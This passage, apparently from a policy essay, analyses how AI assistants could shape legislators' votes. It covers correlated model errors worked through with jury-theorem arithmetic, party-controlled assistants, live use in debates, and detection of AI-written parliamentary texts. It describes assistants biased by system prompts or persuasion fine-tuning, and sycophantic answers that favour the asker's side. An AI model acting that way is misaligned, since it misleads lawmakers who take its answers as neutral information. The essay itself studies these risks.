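Members also hear from people who disagree with the assistant. In the experiments, participants usually gave their final rating straight after one side had made its case, and nobody argued back. A legislator's staff, lobbyists and colleagues may do so within the hour, if the vote isn't sooner. Most of an AI's effect had also faded when researchers followed up months later. A conversation ten minutes before a vote will therefore probably affect it much more than a conversation in January about a bill that comes up in June, which leaves time for the effect to fade and for the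 member to hear objections.

However, a member in a hurry is unlikely to have the kind of conversation that worked best. In the comparison with the debaters, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, nearly as long as Tom Daschle had to get to the floor and vote. A member with that little time might read only one reply. A 294-word reply would take little more than a minute to read, and it could contain many claims that the member has no time to check.

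An assistant seems unlikely to change a member's mind about abortion, but it could plausibly change a vote on a bill that nobody in the office has read. Like Zelizer's briefings, an assistant that leans toward one side may mostly persuade members who were already inclined to agree. Its influence would then be hard to detect, because each vote would look like one the member could have cast anyway.

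### Who can set the lean

Writing about AI persuasion, Vargiu and Nai ask, "who controls this capacity?" For an assistant in a legislature, that question has several possible answers, and the public evidence about them is uneven.

The developer has the most control, because it decides how to train the model. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI intended this. A developer can apparently change how persuasive and truthful its model is as a side effect of other improvements.

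Developers also decide what a model will refuse to argue, as Microsoft does with Copilot's political filters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a contest use the same few models, a supplier could influence the outcome by deciding which positions those models will argue for. Giving both sides equal access would not prevent this. Measuring a lean, as Törnberg and Schimmel did, doesn't show whether anyone chose it.

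The company or institution that sets up an assistant for its users can write its own system prompt. Fisher and colleagues produced both of their biased assistants this way, without retraining the model. The European Parliament will be able to do the same when it runs its own platform, and its officials could make answers more balanced as easily as less balanced. Accounts of the assistants in Washington and Westminster mention no test for political lean.

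Governments have tried to influence assistants they don't supply, as Israel did when it created websites for chatbots to cite. A government or party that supplies an assistant can write its instructions, so it doesn't have to rely on the model finding its pages. Albania's governing party, for example, has planned assistants for its own MPs.

A party could make a small open model more persuasive without a leading developer's help, using the method the researchers used on Llama. It would need a large set of conversations with records of how people's views changed. Few parties have this data, but a party could hire a firm to collect it.

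DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that members of other parties would discount what a party's assistant told them if they knew whose it was. The party's own members have less reason to be suspicious. They expect the whip to argue the party's case and recognise it when they hear it, but they might ask the party's assistant what a bill would cost and take the answer as plain information.

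## What happens when many members consult the same assistant

An assistant that is right more often than a member improves that member's votes. But members who all follow the same assistant are wrong on the same bills, and the chamber can make worse decisions than before. These shared mistakes are called correlated errors. Nobody has measured them in a legislature, but their effect on a vote can be calculated, and since 2025 researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes.

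### The jury theorem

The arithmetic comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its conditions. The question has one correct and one incorrect answer. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. A majority of a larger group is then more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n,

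P(majority right) = Σₕ C(n, h) pʰ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, with h running from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works this out for three voters who are each right two-thirds of the time. All three are right 8/27 of the time and exactly two are right 12/27 of the time, so the majority is right 20/27 of the time, or 74%.

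Now take a chamber of 101 members who are each right 60% of the time, independently, on whether a housing bill would lower rents. At least 51 of them are right about 98% of the time, because the members who get it right usually outvote the rest. Then let k members copy one assistant that is right 70% of the time:

P(chamber right) = 0.7 × Q(51 − k) + 0.3 × Q(51)

Here Q(m) is the probability that at least m of the other 101 − k members are right. With 30 followers, there are 71 others. When the assistant is right, a correct majority needs only 21 of them to be right, which is practically certain. When the assistant is wrong, it needs 51, but on average only about 43 are right, and they reach 51 less than 3% of the time. The chamber is therefore right about 71% of the time (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.03).

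| Members who copy the assistant | Chamber right when the assistant is wrong | Chamber right overall | Average member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 98% | 60% |
| 10 | 81% | 94% | 61% |
| 20 | 34% | 80% | 62% |
| 30 | 3% | 71% | 63% |
| 101 | 0% | 70% | 70% |

Each member who follows the assistant votes correctly more often than before, but the chamber as a whole is right less often. Once 51 members follow it, the other members' votes can't change the outcome. The followers don't have to be the same people each time. If every member copied the assistant on a random 30% of questions, the chamber would be right about 72% of the time. This is a version of a classical model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability.

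Voters can also make the same mistake without copying anyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit Krishna Ladha with showing in the 1990s that shared information usually has this effect. Their own version of the theorem is more modest, concluding that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible however large they get. Even with secret ballots, a chamber whose members all get their evidence from one assistant can't expect to be right more often than that evidence points the right way.

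Estlund shows that voters can follow a leader and still be right or wrong independently of each other. In his example the leader is right 80% of the time. Two voters who give some weight to the leader's view each improve from 55% to 60% accuracy, and whether one is right remains independent of whether the other is. The numbers are rather contrived. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are always right or wrong together, and independence survives only because they coincide less often than chance would predict when the leader is right. Few chambers would meet these conditions. Still, the example shows that the harm comes from being wrong together, so members who weigh an assistant's answer against other things they know, each in their own way, should do less damage than members who copy it.

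### Compared with a few specialists

The 98% figure is much too high for a real legislature, because members already follow shared cues. Goodin and Spiekermann ask in *Epistemic aspects of representative government* how much better informed a small group must be to make up for having fewer independent votes. The same question applies when an assistant replaces a handful of specialists.

Suppose all 101 members follow specialists whose followings are about equal in size. The chamber is right when most of the specialists are.

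| Each specialist is right | One specialist | Three specialists | Five specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% of the time | 80% | 90% | 94% |

*How often the chamber is right if the specialists' errors are independent.*

The table shows how often an assistant that everyone followed would have to be right to do equally well. To match five specialists who are each right 70% of the time, it would have to be right 84% of the time. If the five specialists are each right only 60% of the time, an assistant that is right 70% of the time does slightly better than they do. If the majority party simply follows its committee chair, only one person's judgement counts already, so any assistant that is right more often than the chair is an improvement.

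Real chambers fall between the two baselines. If 50 members follow five specialists who are right 70% of the time and the other 51 decide for themselves, the chamber is right about 90% of the time. If those 50 instead follow one assistant that is also right 70% of the time, the figure falls to 70%. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because specialists on one committee hear the same witnesses and lobbyists, so they already share some errors.

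Many votes also depend on values, and critics of jury theorems doubt that such votes have a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether to give the health system more money depends on normative questions as well as facts. Jury theorems apply more easily to the factual questions, such as whether the money would shorten waiting lists.

The problem remains when many members vote on their values. Suppose 40 of the 101 members will support a bill whatever it does and 40 will oppose it. The other 21 settle the outcome, and if each of them is independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 83% of the time. But if 11 of them follow the assistant, its answer decides the vote. In a close partisan vote, fewer members are open to a shared error, but fewer are needed to change the result. On a lopsided vote, a few mistaken members make no difference. Sycophancy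 complicates the count, since an assistant that gives each party a different answer splits its followers.

### Different assistants, similar mistakes

Members could use different systems to avoid relying entirely on one. This helps only if the systems make different mistakes, and the evidence is that they often make the same ones.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Random guessing is a weak baseline,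 though, because people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers.

Law is closer to a legislator's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A member can't usually tell in advance which model will be best on a subject, so the vote might still be a sensible choice. An assistant that was right 90.5% of the time would also beat five specialists who were each right 70% of the time. But the likely effects of a new bill are harder to get right than an exam question about existing law.

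Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on open-ended mathematics problems and found that all 67 got the same 5.2% wrong. That is more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together, though the exact figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. On graduate-level science questions that required a written answer, the models all got the same 12.7% wrong. Chen points out that when every model gets a question wrong, neither voting among the models nor any rule for choosing between them can produce the right answer.

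Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The models did fail together, but partly because the same events were hard to predict.

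Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, an online community's forecasts moved towards the truth, with no detectable further shift towards the models' answers. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also skilled and much more accurate than the models, so hurried legislators might be easier to influence.

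Some evidence points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini (0.12), though a group of weaker models had a mean correlation of 0.90. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as two Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was 0.07. An office that wants a second opinion may therefore get more from a different class of model than from another provider's leading model, with some loss of accuracy.

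None of these tests included questions about pending legislation. On an obscure bill, web search would probably make the assistants' errors more alike, because they would all find the same few pages.

AlgorithmWatch gives a possible example from government. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs, including high rates on some very poor countries. Observers worked out a simple formula that produced the rates, and found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, along with warnings about its risks. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove a chatbot was the source, and a formula that simple could also have occurred to a person. But if officials did ask a chatbot, asking a second one would have seemed to confirm the first one's answer.

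### Arguments that sound alike

A chamber also needs its members to think of different objections. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. Participants chose how much to use it, and 12 refused to have it write any of their essay, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

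The second part of the study avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 students' essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three companies' models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in various directions, while the models made larger changes that moved all the essays in much the same direction, whichever model was used. The models altered the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", and Claude Haiku's version added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

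Other experiments had similar results. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews one in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. Another compared 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Most such research compares purely human writing with purely machine writing, but a legislator's speech is usually a mixture.

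AI use may change which considerations people apply. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and found that 21% of the reviews were AI-generated. These put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance than human reviews did, and scored papers one point higher on average. If staff on several committees summarised evidence with similar models, a consideration that the models tend to neglect could be missing from every summary. This is an inference from academic reviewing, but a chamber would find such an omission hard to notice because no summary would mention the point.

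### Three ways the network of cues could change

**Members ask the assistant instead of the specialist.** The effect on error follows from the table of specialists and depends on how good the specialists were and how many of them the assistant replaces. The assistant more predictably weakens the incentive to become a specialist. Learning a subject takes years, and part of the reward is that colleagues follow the specialist's lead. If half of those colleagues stop, some members will decide that serving on the agriculture committee isn't worth the time. But the assistant also makes learning easier, so a part-time legislator with no staff might become a specialist when that would otherwise have been impossible. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

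Ties across parties would probably weaken. Fong argues that a conversation with an expert colleague conveys more than the colleague's vote does, and that such conversations sometimes happen by chance. A member who gets a good summary from an assistant has one fewer reason to seek cues from colleagues in the other party, which Fong found to be the most influential kind.

When specialists consult the same assistant and pass on its answer, it can affect the chamber's votes even if few members use it. Suppose five specialists are each independently right 70% of the time and each has about 20 followers, so the chamber is right 84% of the time. If two of them start repeating one assistant that is also right 70% of the time, the chamber is right 78% of the time. If three do, it is right 70% of the time. A survey would then find only three AI users among the 101 members, even though the assistant's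 answer would determine every vote.

The followers believe they are relying on a colleague who has studied the bill. Fong assumes in his analysis that members do not pass on cues they receive from others, and notes that if they do, his method underestimates the influence of cues. Officemates influenced each other in Zelizer's experiments, which suggests that an assistant's answer could spread easily between members. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar risk in ministries, where an answer may pass from junior officials up to the minister without anyone questioning the trade-offs in it.

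This arrangement lets specialists keep their standing with less work, which gives members an incentive to look expert without becoming so. Members also still seek advice from colleagues in other parties, so the assistant's errors spread across party lines. A member who learns that a trusted opponent's advice was wrong and came from a chatbot may stop asking that opponent for advice.

**Members use the assistant to check the specialist.** This is the most promising of the changes, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time. The assistant also contradicts the specialist on 70% of the specialist's mistakes. But it raises as many false alarms as it catches mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, though it gives the member a reason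 to go back and ask.

| Correlation between the two sources' errors | Share of the specialist's mistakes the assistant contradicts | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 77% |
| 1 (the specialist repeated the same assistant) | 0% | 70% |

The middle row uses roughly the correlation that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured between leading models. It shows what might happen if the specialist had relied on one company's assistant and the member checked with another's. The bottom row is worse than no check, because the member becomes more confident for no reason. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditing model shared as many errors with the model it was checking when the two came from different families as when they came from the same family. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts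 with a decisive one helped more. That result comes from only six combinations of models.

Checking specialists' advice with an assistant should strengthen the incentive to become expert, since a specialist who expects questions will prepare for them. It could also help members trust an opponent whose advice holds up. But some assistants rate an argument lower because of who it is attributed to, or lean towards the asker's side. If they do so when checking advice, most of the sound advice they wrongly flag will come from specialists in the other party.

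### Why it helps to know what an adviser wants

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of advice from an interested party. In their model, an adviser knows a fact that the listener needs, wants a somewhat different decision than the listener does, and can say anything without penalty.

Suppose the right subsidy for a programme, from the member's point of view, could be anything from $0 to $100 million. A colleague knows the figure but always wants $10 million more than the member does. If the member believed whatever number the colleague gave, the colleague would add $10 million. If the member subtracted $10 million, the colleague would add $20 million, so no exact number is credible. The colleague can still credibly report that the right subsidy is "small" (below $30 million) or "large" (above it), and the member then chooses the middle of the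 range, $15 million or $65 million. If the right subsidy is exactly $30 million, the colleague would like $40 million, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by lying. The colleague could credibly use more categories if the conflict of interest were smaller, but could convey nothing if it were above $25 million.

The model explains why members look for experts who share their outlook, and how they can still use advice from those who don't if they know which way the adviser leans. Suppose a bill is equally likely to be good or bad from the member's point of view. A colleague who likes spending supports every good bill and half the bad ones, so a "yes" makes the bill 67% likely to be good and a "no" means it is bad. A colleague who dislikes spending opposes every bad bill and half the good ones, so a "yes" means the bill is good. If the member can't tell which kind of colleague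 is speaking and thinks both equally likely, a "yes" makes the bill 75% likely to be good. The member then trusts a "yes" too much from the first colleague and too little from the second, and can't recognize the most useful signal, which is advice that goes against the adviser's leaning.

An assistant usually puts the member in that position, and its lean can vary by subject. Unlike the colleague, the assistant doesn't adjust its claims to anticipate how much the member will discount them. If members knew that it overstated every subsidy by $10 million, they could subtract that amount, but without knowing about the error, they can't correct for it.

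In the theory, not knowing an adviser's lean doesn't always hurt a member. If the colleague in the subsidy example were equally likely to want $10 million more or $10 million less, the member's typical error would fall slightly, from about $17.6 million to $16 million, because the two possible leans partly offset each other. That result requires balanced leans, but the models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested all leaned the same way by default.

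Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel applied this kind of model to Congress in 1987. In their account, a committee will study a subject only if its members get something in return. The chamber can give them some influence over the result, for instance by limiting amendments to the committee's bill, and it gets better information in exchange. This arrangement benefits the chamber as long as the committee's preferences aren't too far from its own and it can't get the information on better terms elsewhere. An assistant that seems to supply the same information without any such concession makes the arrangement look like a poor one. If the chamber then gives committees less influence, it may have nobody a few years later who knows enough to tell when the assistant is wrong.

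### One assistant for all, or one for each party

If each party used its own assistant, fewer members would repeat the same assistant's errors. In the original example, 30 followers of one assistant reduced the chamber's accuracy to 71%. If 15 of them followed one assistant and 15 another, and each assistant was right 70% of the time with independent errors, the chamber would be right about 89% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.4, it would be right about 82% of the time. The improvement may be much smaller if the two parties license the same model and change only the system prompt.

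The benefit also disappears if everyone votes with their party. In a chamber divided 51 to 50, the majority party's assistant would determine every outcome, and the chamber would be right 70% of the time, the same as if all 101 members had shared one system.

Members can see that a party's assistant serves that party, so opponents will take notice if it estimates that the party's own bill would cost more than promised. But if two parties start from different estimates of a bill's cost, they may spend the debate disputing the estimates and never discuss whether the bill is worth the money.

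Members who consult the same assistant share its errors, but they also argue from the same figures, and correcting a mistake once corrects it for all of them. Legislatures already accept this trade-off with their research offices. But a research office publishes papers under its own name, which anyone can challenge, while an assistant answers privately and may word its answers differently for each member.

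How much harm either arrangement does depends partly on whether members talk to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion achieves most when members start with different sources, because they have more to exchange. Two party assistants would give them more to exchange than one. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2024) finds that discussion before a vote can correct the overcounting of widely shared evidence, but identifies four exceptions in which discussion makes the majority less likely to be right. If thirty members each report that the bill would cost $2 billion, their colleagues may hear thirty pieces of evidence, but can count them as one if the members mention that they all asked the same assistant.

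## Assistants consulted while a debate is under way

Discussion can correct a shared mistake only if members listen to each other, and consulting an assistant during the debate takes some of their attention. A long answer takes about 75 seconds to read. In that time, a member speaking at 150 words a minute says nearly 190 words, enough to make an argument and answer the obvious objection to it.

A member who consults an assistant in the chamber or a committee room rarely has time to open the links in its answer or have an aide who knows the subject read it first, as could happen if the member asked in the office the day before. An opponent or a witness may also be waiting for a reply, which makes it awkward for the member to admit to being unsure. One advantage of live use is that the person who made a doubtful claim is still in the room to answer for it.

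No known study has measured how consulting an AI assistant during a legislative debate affects that debate. The evidence comes from plans, legislators' accounts of what they do, and experiments on people who are not legislators.

### Albania's 83 assistants

Albania has the most ambitious plan. In October 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in Berlin that each of his Socialist Party's 83 members in the 140-seat parliament would get an AI assistant. He described the assistants as the children of Diella, an AI assistant that he said was "pregnant". The country had launched Diella that January to guide people through online government services, and in September Rama had named it a minister and given it responsibility for public tenders.

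According to Euronews' *Albania’s AI minister is ‘pregnant’ with 83 digital assistants, prime minister says*, the assistants the prime minister joked about would follow sessions, take notes and advise members on how to react to particular legislation. They would also have information on European Union law. A member who had left the hall could find out what had been said, whether anyone had mentioned them, and whom to "counterattack".

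Consulting an assistant during a debate requires little new technology. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025), in which parliaments describe how their systems should work, includes an entry from Canada's House of Commons on live transcripts and one from Italy's Chamber of Deputies on live subtitles. The Italian entry warns that speech recognition may fail on dialects and on terms missing from its training data, as "COVID-19" once was. An assistant summarizing a faulty transcript would repeat its errors.

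AI tools have already made mistakes about who said what in a parliament. In December 2025 the Labour MP Justin Madders complained to the House of Commons that Google's AI had reported him speaking in favour of digital ID in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025) records that he was in the main chamber at the time, speaking on a different bill. The AI had also reported that he voted, although Westminster Hall doesn't usually hold votes. An assistant with a transcript of the session should make fewer such errors than a search tool. But a member who hurries back to answer an attack reported by an assistant has little chance to check that it happened.

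The plan would also make it easier to join a debate without having heard it, which some chambers discourage. Hansard (2025), the official record of the UK Parliament, shows an MP in September 2025 refusing to take a question from a colleague who had missed the start of the debate. Such conventions give members a reason to sit through speeches, and a good summary weakens that reason. But most members already miss most debates, and a summary might leave them better informed than they are now. If Zelizer's *Talking Shops* is a guide, though, it would be a poor substitute for attending.

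If all 83 assistants ran on one system, a single error could reach every member of the majority party, which has 12 more votes than the 71 needed for a majority of the whole parliament. The opposition would have no assistants of this kind.

In 2025, the press expected the assistants to be working by the end of 2026, but as of early December 2026 no known report showed one in use in the parliament. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme. Members would have to trust that agency if it also built their assistants, though the allegation doesn't show that anything is wrong with the software.

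In October, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge from 39 opposition members to the decrees behind Diella's appointment. It ruled that the decrees were not open to this kind of review and that the members lacked standing to challenge them. *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the court also said AI cannot replace public powers or accountability. The ruling has little effect on AI assistants in parliament, since a member who follows an assistant's advice still casts the vote.

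### Checking a witness in the room

The strongest case for live use comes from Vermont Representative Monique Priestley, who told The Economist that she uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings and has "actually caught lobbyists in lies."

She has good reason to check. In 2024 she was a lead sponsor of a privacy bill that passed Vermont's House unanimously, but the Senate then heavily weakened it amid opposition from industry lobbyists. *State Lawmakers Testify About Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing*, published by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also quotes a lawmaker who had watched a new objection spread until "certain legislators have that talking point near the end". Challenging a false claim in the hearing can stop it from spreading this way, because the other committee members hear the claim and the correction together. A correction sent the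 next day would reach fewer of them.

This is one legislator's account, and The Economist gives no example of a lie she caught or of a time the assistant was wrong. Priestley has also worked in technology for more than two decades, according to Future Caucus' *Representative Monique Priestley (D-VT)*, so she is probably better than most members at recognising a bad answer.

A fairly accurate assistant can still raise a lot of false alarms. Suppose 10% of a lobbyist's factual claims are false, and the assistant flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Then

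P(claim is false | assistant flags it) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

A member who accused the lobbyist of lying after every flag would be wrong slightly more than half the time. Asking where the figure came from would do little harm whether or not the lobbyist was lying, and would give the lobbyist a chance to answer.

Some disputed claims are also true in one sense and misleading in another. The September 2025 debate was about a treaty under which Britain would hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius and pay to keep a military base there. One MP asked whether the deal would still be good value at £35 billion, and a Labour speaker replied that the official cost was £3.5 billion. According to Hansard, a Conservative later explained that three figures were in circulation: about £34 billion in cash payments, £10 billion after adjusting for inflation, and £3.4 billion as the "net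 present value", which also counts later payments for less than earlier ones. He thought net present value was the wrong method for a question of sovereignty, and quoted the House of Commons Library's view that its use here was unusual.

An assistant that returned only one of these figures would have made honest opponents who cited another appear to be lying. One that listed all three, with a line explaining each, could have cleared up the confusion in seconds and let the MPs argue about which measure was appropriate. A live check works much better when the member asks "Why might they have a different figure?" instead of "Is that true?"

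### Chile's assistants for argument

Chile's Chamber of Deputies has designed tools specifically for debate. Its CAMINAR platform includes an "argumentation assistant" and a "parliamentary debate assistant", both of which members and officials can use. The IPU published the designs, which date from August 2024, but they do not show whether anyone has used the tools in a debate.

| | Argumentation assistant | Parliamentary debate assistant |
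|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Bills and motions under discussion, laws and regulations, background documents, the model's own knowledge | The same, plus transcripts of past sessions |
| Outputs | Arguments for or against a legislative text | Answers about past debates, including who said what and how members voted |
| Stated risks | Unintended uses, people blaming the tool for its content, excessive or contradictory biases, leaving too much to the model, the need for constant human checking | The need for constant human checking |

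The argumentation assistant is meant to improve debate by helping members build fuller proposals. It can argue either side, and its design lets users try out arguments "with and without biases". A member could prepare well by using it the evening before a debate to find the best case against their own bill, but could also use it in the chamber to produce a rebuttal to a speech they had barely heard.

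Chile's measures of success are accuracy (where an answer can be right or wrong), speed and "legislative coherence". They wouldn't distinguish these uses, because a tool could do well on all three even if members stopped responding to each other.

The debate assistant is less worrying in one respect, because it covers past debates, not the current one. Members might use it to learn why an earlier version of a bill failed and avoid repeating the mistake. But it also retrieves "literal statements", so a member could find in seconds what an opponent said about pensions six years ago. Using the quotation is fair if it is accurate and in context. The design calls for human checking "at all times", but a member who is already standing up to speak can hardly check it.

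### Scoring a prompted reply

The Discourse Quality Index is a standard way for researchers to score parliamentary debate. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues published it in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) and illustrated it with a House of Commons debate. The index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle disagreements by giving reasons that others can accept or challenge. Coders read the record of a debate, pick out the speeches that demand or oppose an action, and score each on several components.

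No known study has applied the index to speeches prompted by an assistant, so the last two columns below are predictions.

| Component | What coders look for | Likely effect of a prompted reply | Would a high score show that the member had listened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Whether others disrupt the speaker | Little | No |
| Level of justification | How many complete reasons the speaker gives | Higher | No, since the reasons could come from a briefing |
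| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests or to the common good | Higher, because such appeals are easy to add | No |
| Respect for groups | How the speaker talks about the people a policy would help | Higher, unless the member asked for an attack | No |
| Respect for demands | How the speaker treats what opponents are asking for | The same | Only weakly |
| Respect for counterarguments | Whether the speaker ignores, dismisses, acknowledges or values them | Higher | Much less than before |
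| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker holds a position or offers an alternative or a compromise | Higher, if the member is free to compromise | Partly |

If members consulted assistants during a debate, the justification score would lose most of its value. A speaker reaches the top level by giving two complete reasons, each explaining how the proposal would lead to the result. Many members give fewer when speaking without preparation, but an assistant can supply two in a short paragraph.

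The score for counterarguments has been the best sign of listening, since members who can state an opponent's objection fairly have probably heard it, or at least thought about it. An assistant following the debate could write, "My colleague is right that rents may fall in the first year, but builders would then start fewer homes." A member who had been reading a phone during the colleague's speech could read this out and get a high score. The other members would still benefit from hearing the objection answered, so the score would still measure the quality of what was said, but it would no longer be good evidence that the speaker had listened to the objection or thought about it.

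Compromise is harder to fake than other signs that members are listening to each other. An assistant can draft a mediating proposal in seconds, but a member who offers one has to defend it to their party and may have to vote for it. If opponents accept the proposal and the member stands by it, at least one side has probably listened to the other.

The index has never measured sincerity, because coders can't observe whether speakers mean what they say. The omission was reasonable when a speaker who gave good reasons and answered objections had usually done some of the thinking, or had an aide who had. When members can consult an assistant in the chamber, a better test is how they respond after the prepared reply. A member who has understood an argument can usually answer an unexpected question about it or notice when an opponent has misunderstood it.

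### "I rise to speak"

In the House of Commons, arguments about AI have so far mainly concerned prepared speeches. The Conservative MP Luke Evans gave the first AI-written speech in Parliament in 2022, according to PoliticsHome, and Mike Reader says many MPs now draft speeches with tools such as ChatGPT. During the Chagos debate in September 2025, the Conservative Tom Tugendhat complained that Labour members kept saying "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism and a sign of ChatGPT.

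Some counts support his claim. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* (2025) reports that the Pimlico Journal, an online magazine, found "I rise to speak" 635 times in 2025 by the time of its count, compared with 231 times in 2024. TechRound's *ChatGPT Takes Over The Commons* reports that the Journal also found more use of words such as "underscores" and "streamline" since ChatGPT's launch. But the 2024 election makes that year a poor baseline, as it does for PoliticsHome's counts, and MPs have used "I rise to speak" for almost 200 years.

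Even if chatbots have made the phrase more common, its use doesn't show that a chatbot wrote a particular speech. PoliticsHome counted 227 uses by MPs and peers in 2023 and 601 in 2025. If the number would not have risen without chatbots, and ChatGPT produced all 374 extra uses, it would account for 62% of the 2025 total. Anyone who accused a speaker because of the phrase would still be wrong 38% of the time. The count could also understate chatbot use, because after Tugendhat's complaint, anyone reading out a chatbot's speech had good reason to delete the opening.

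Speeches can also sound alike because a party has sent its members the same briefing, with or without a chatbot. In the Chagos debate, Hansard records two Labour MPs each comparing the yearly cost of the base to 0.2% of the defence budget, and the total to the previous government's spending on wasted protective equipment. Tugendhat himself mentioned "the Whips' briefings", and another Conservative noticed that much of a minister's speech had already appeared in a letter the minister had sent him. *Defence* (Lewis, 2025) reproduces a complaint from the same debate about government backbenchers "slavishly reading their scripts", which doesn't mention AI. A chatbot could make a shared briefing harder to notice by rewording it for each member.

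Better detection methods weigh many features of a text at once. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. It gives each text a score

s = α + Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is how often a word or pair of words i appears, wᵢ is its weight, and α is a constant. A positive score points to AI. Each weight starts as

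wᵢ = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀)

where c₁ and c₀ are the numbers of times the word or pair appears in the AI-written and the human texts. One that appears 60 times in the AI texts and 20 times in the human ones starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights. When judging single paragraphs of British text, the researchers ignored any score between −5 and 5 as too uncertain, so one suspicious phrase would rarely be enough.

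The program classified 0.1% of British texts from 2021 as entirely AI-written, and 2.1% of those from early 2026. In Sweden the share rose from 0.03% in 2021–22 to 6.5% in 2025–26. The share of British texts with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 2.4% to 15.5%. Hardly anyone in Parliament can have been using a language model in 2021, so the 2.4% is roughly the rate of false alarms. None of the texts in either country included a disclosure of AI use.

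These results are much better evidence than a count of one phrase, but they don't settle the argument about speeches, because the researchers deliberately avoided transcripts of speech. They used British written statements, which ministers' departments usually prepare, and Swedish members' written motions. The 2021 texts also can't show how the program handles later changes in human style, such as those that came with Britain's new government in 2024 or with people picking up chatbots' habits from reading them. A change of government is unlikely to explain the whole trend, though, because use rose steadily in Sweden, which had the same government from 2022.

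Knowing who wrote a speech would not help us much in judging whether the member believes it. Ministers have long read out speeches that officials wrote, and some of those ministers understand the subject very well.

### Mediating and taking sides

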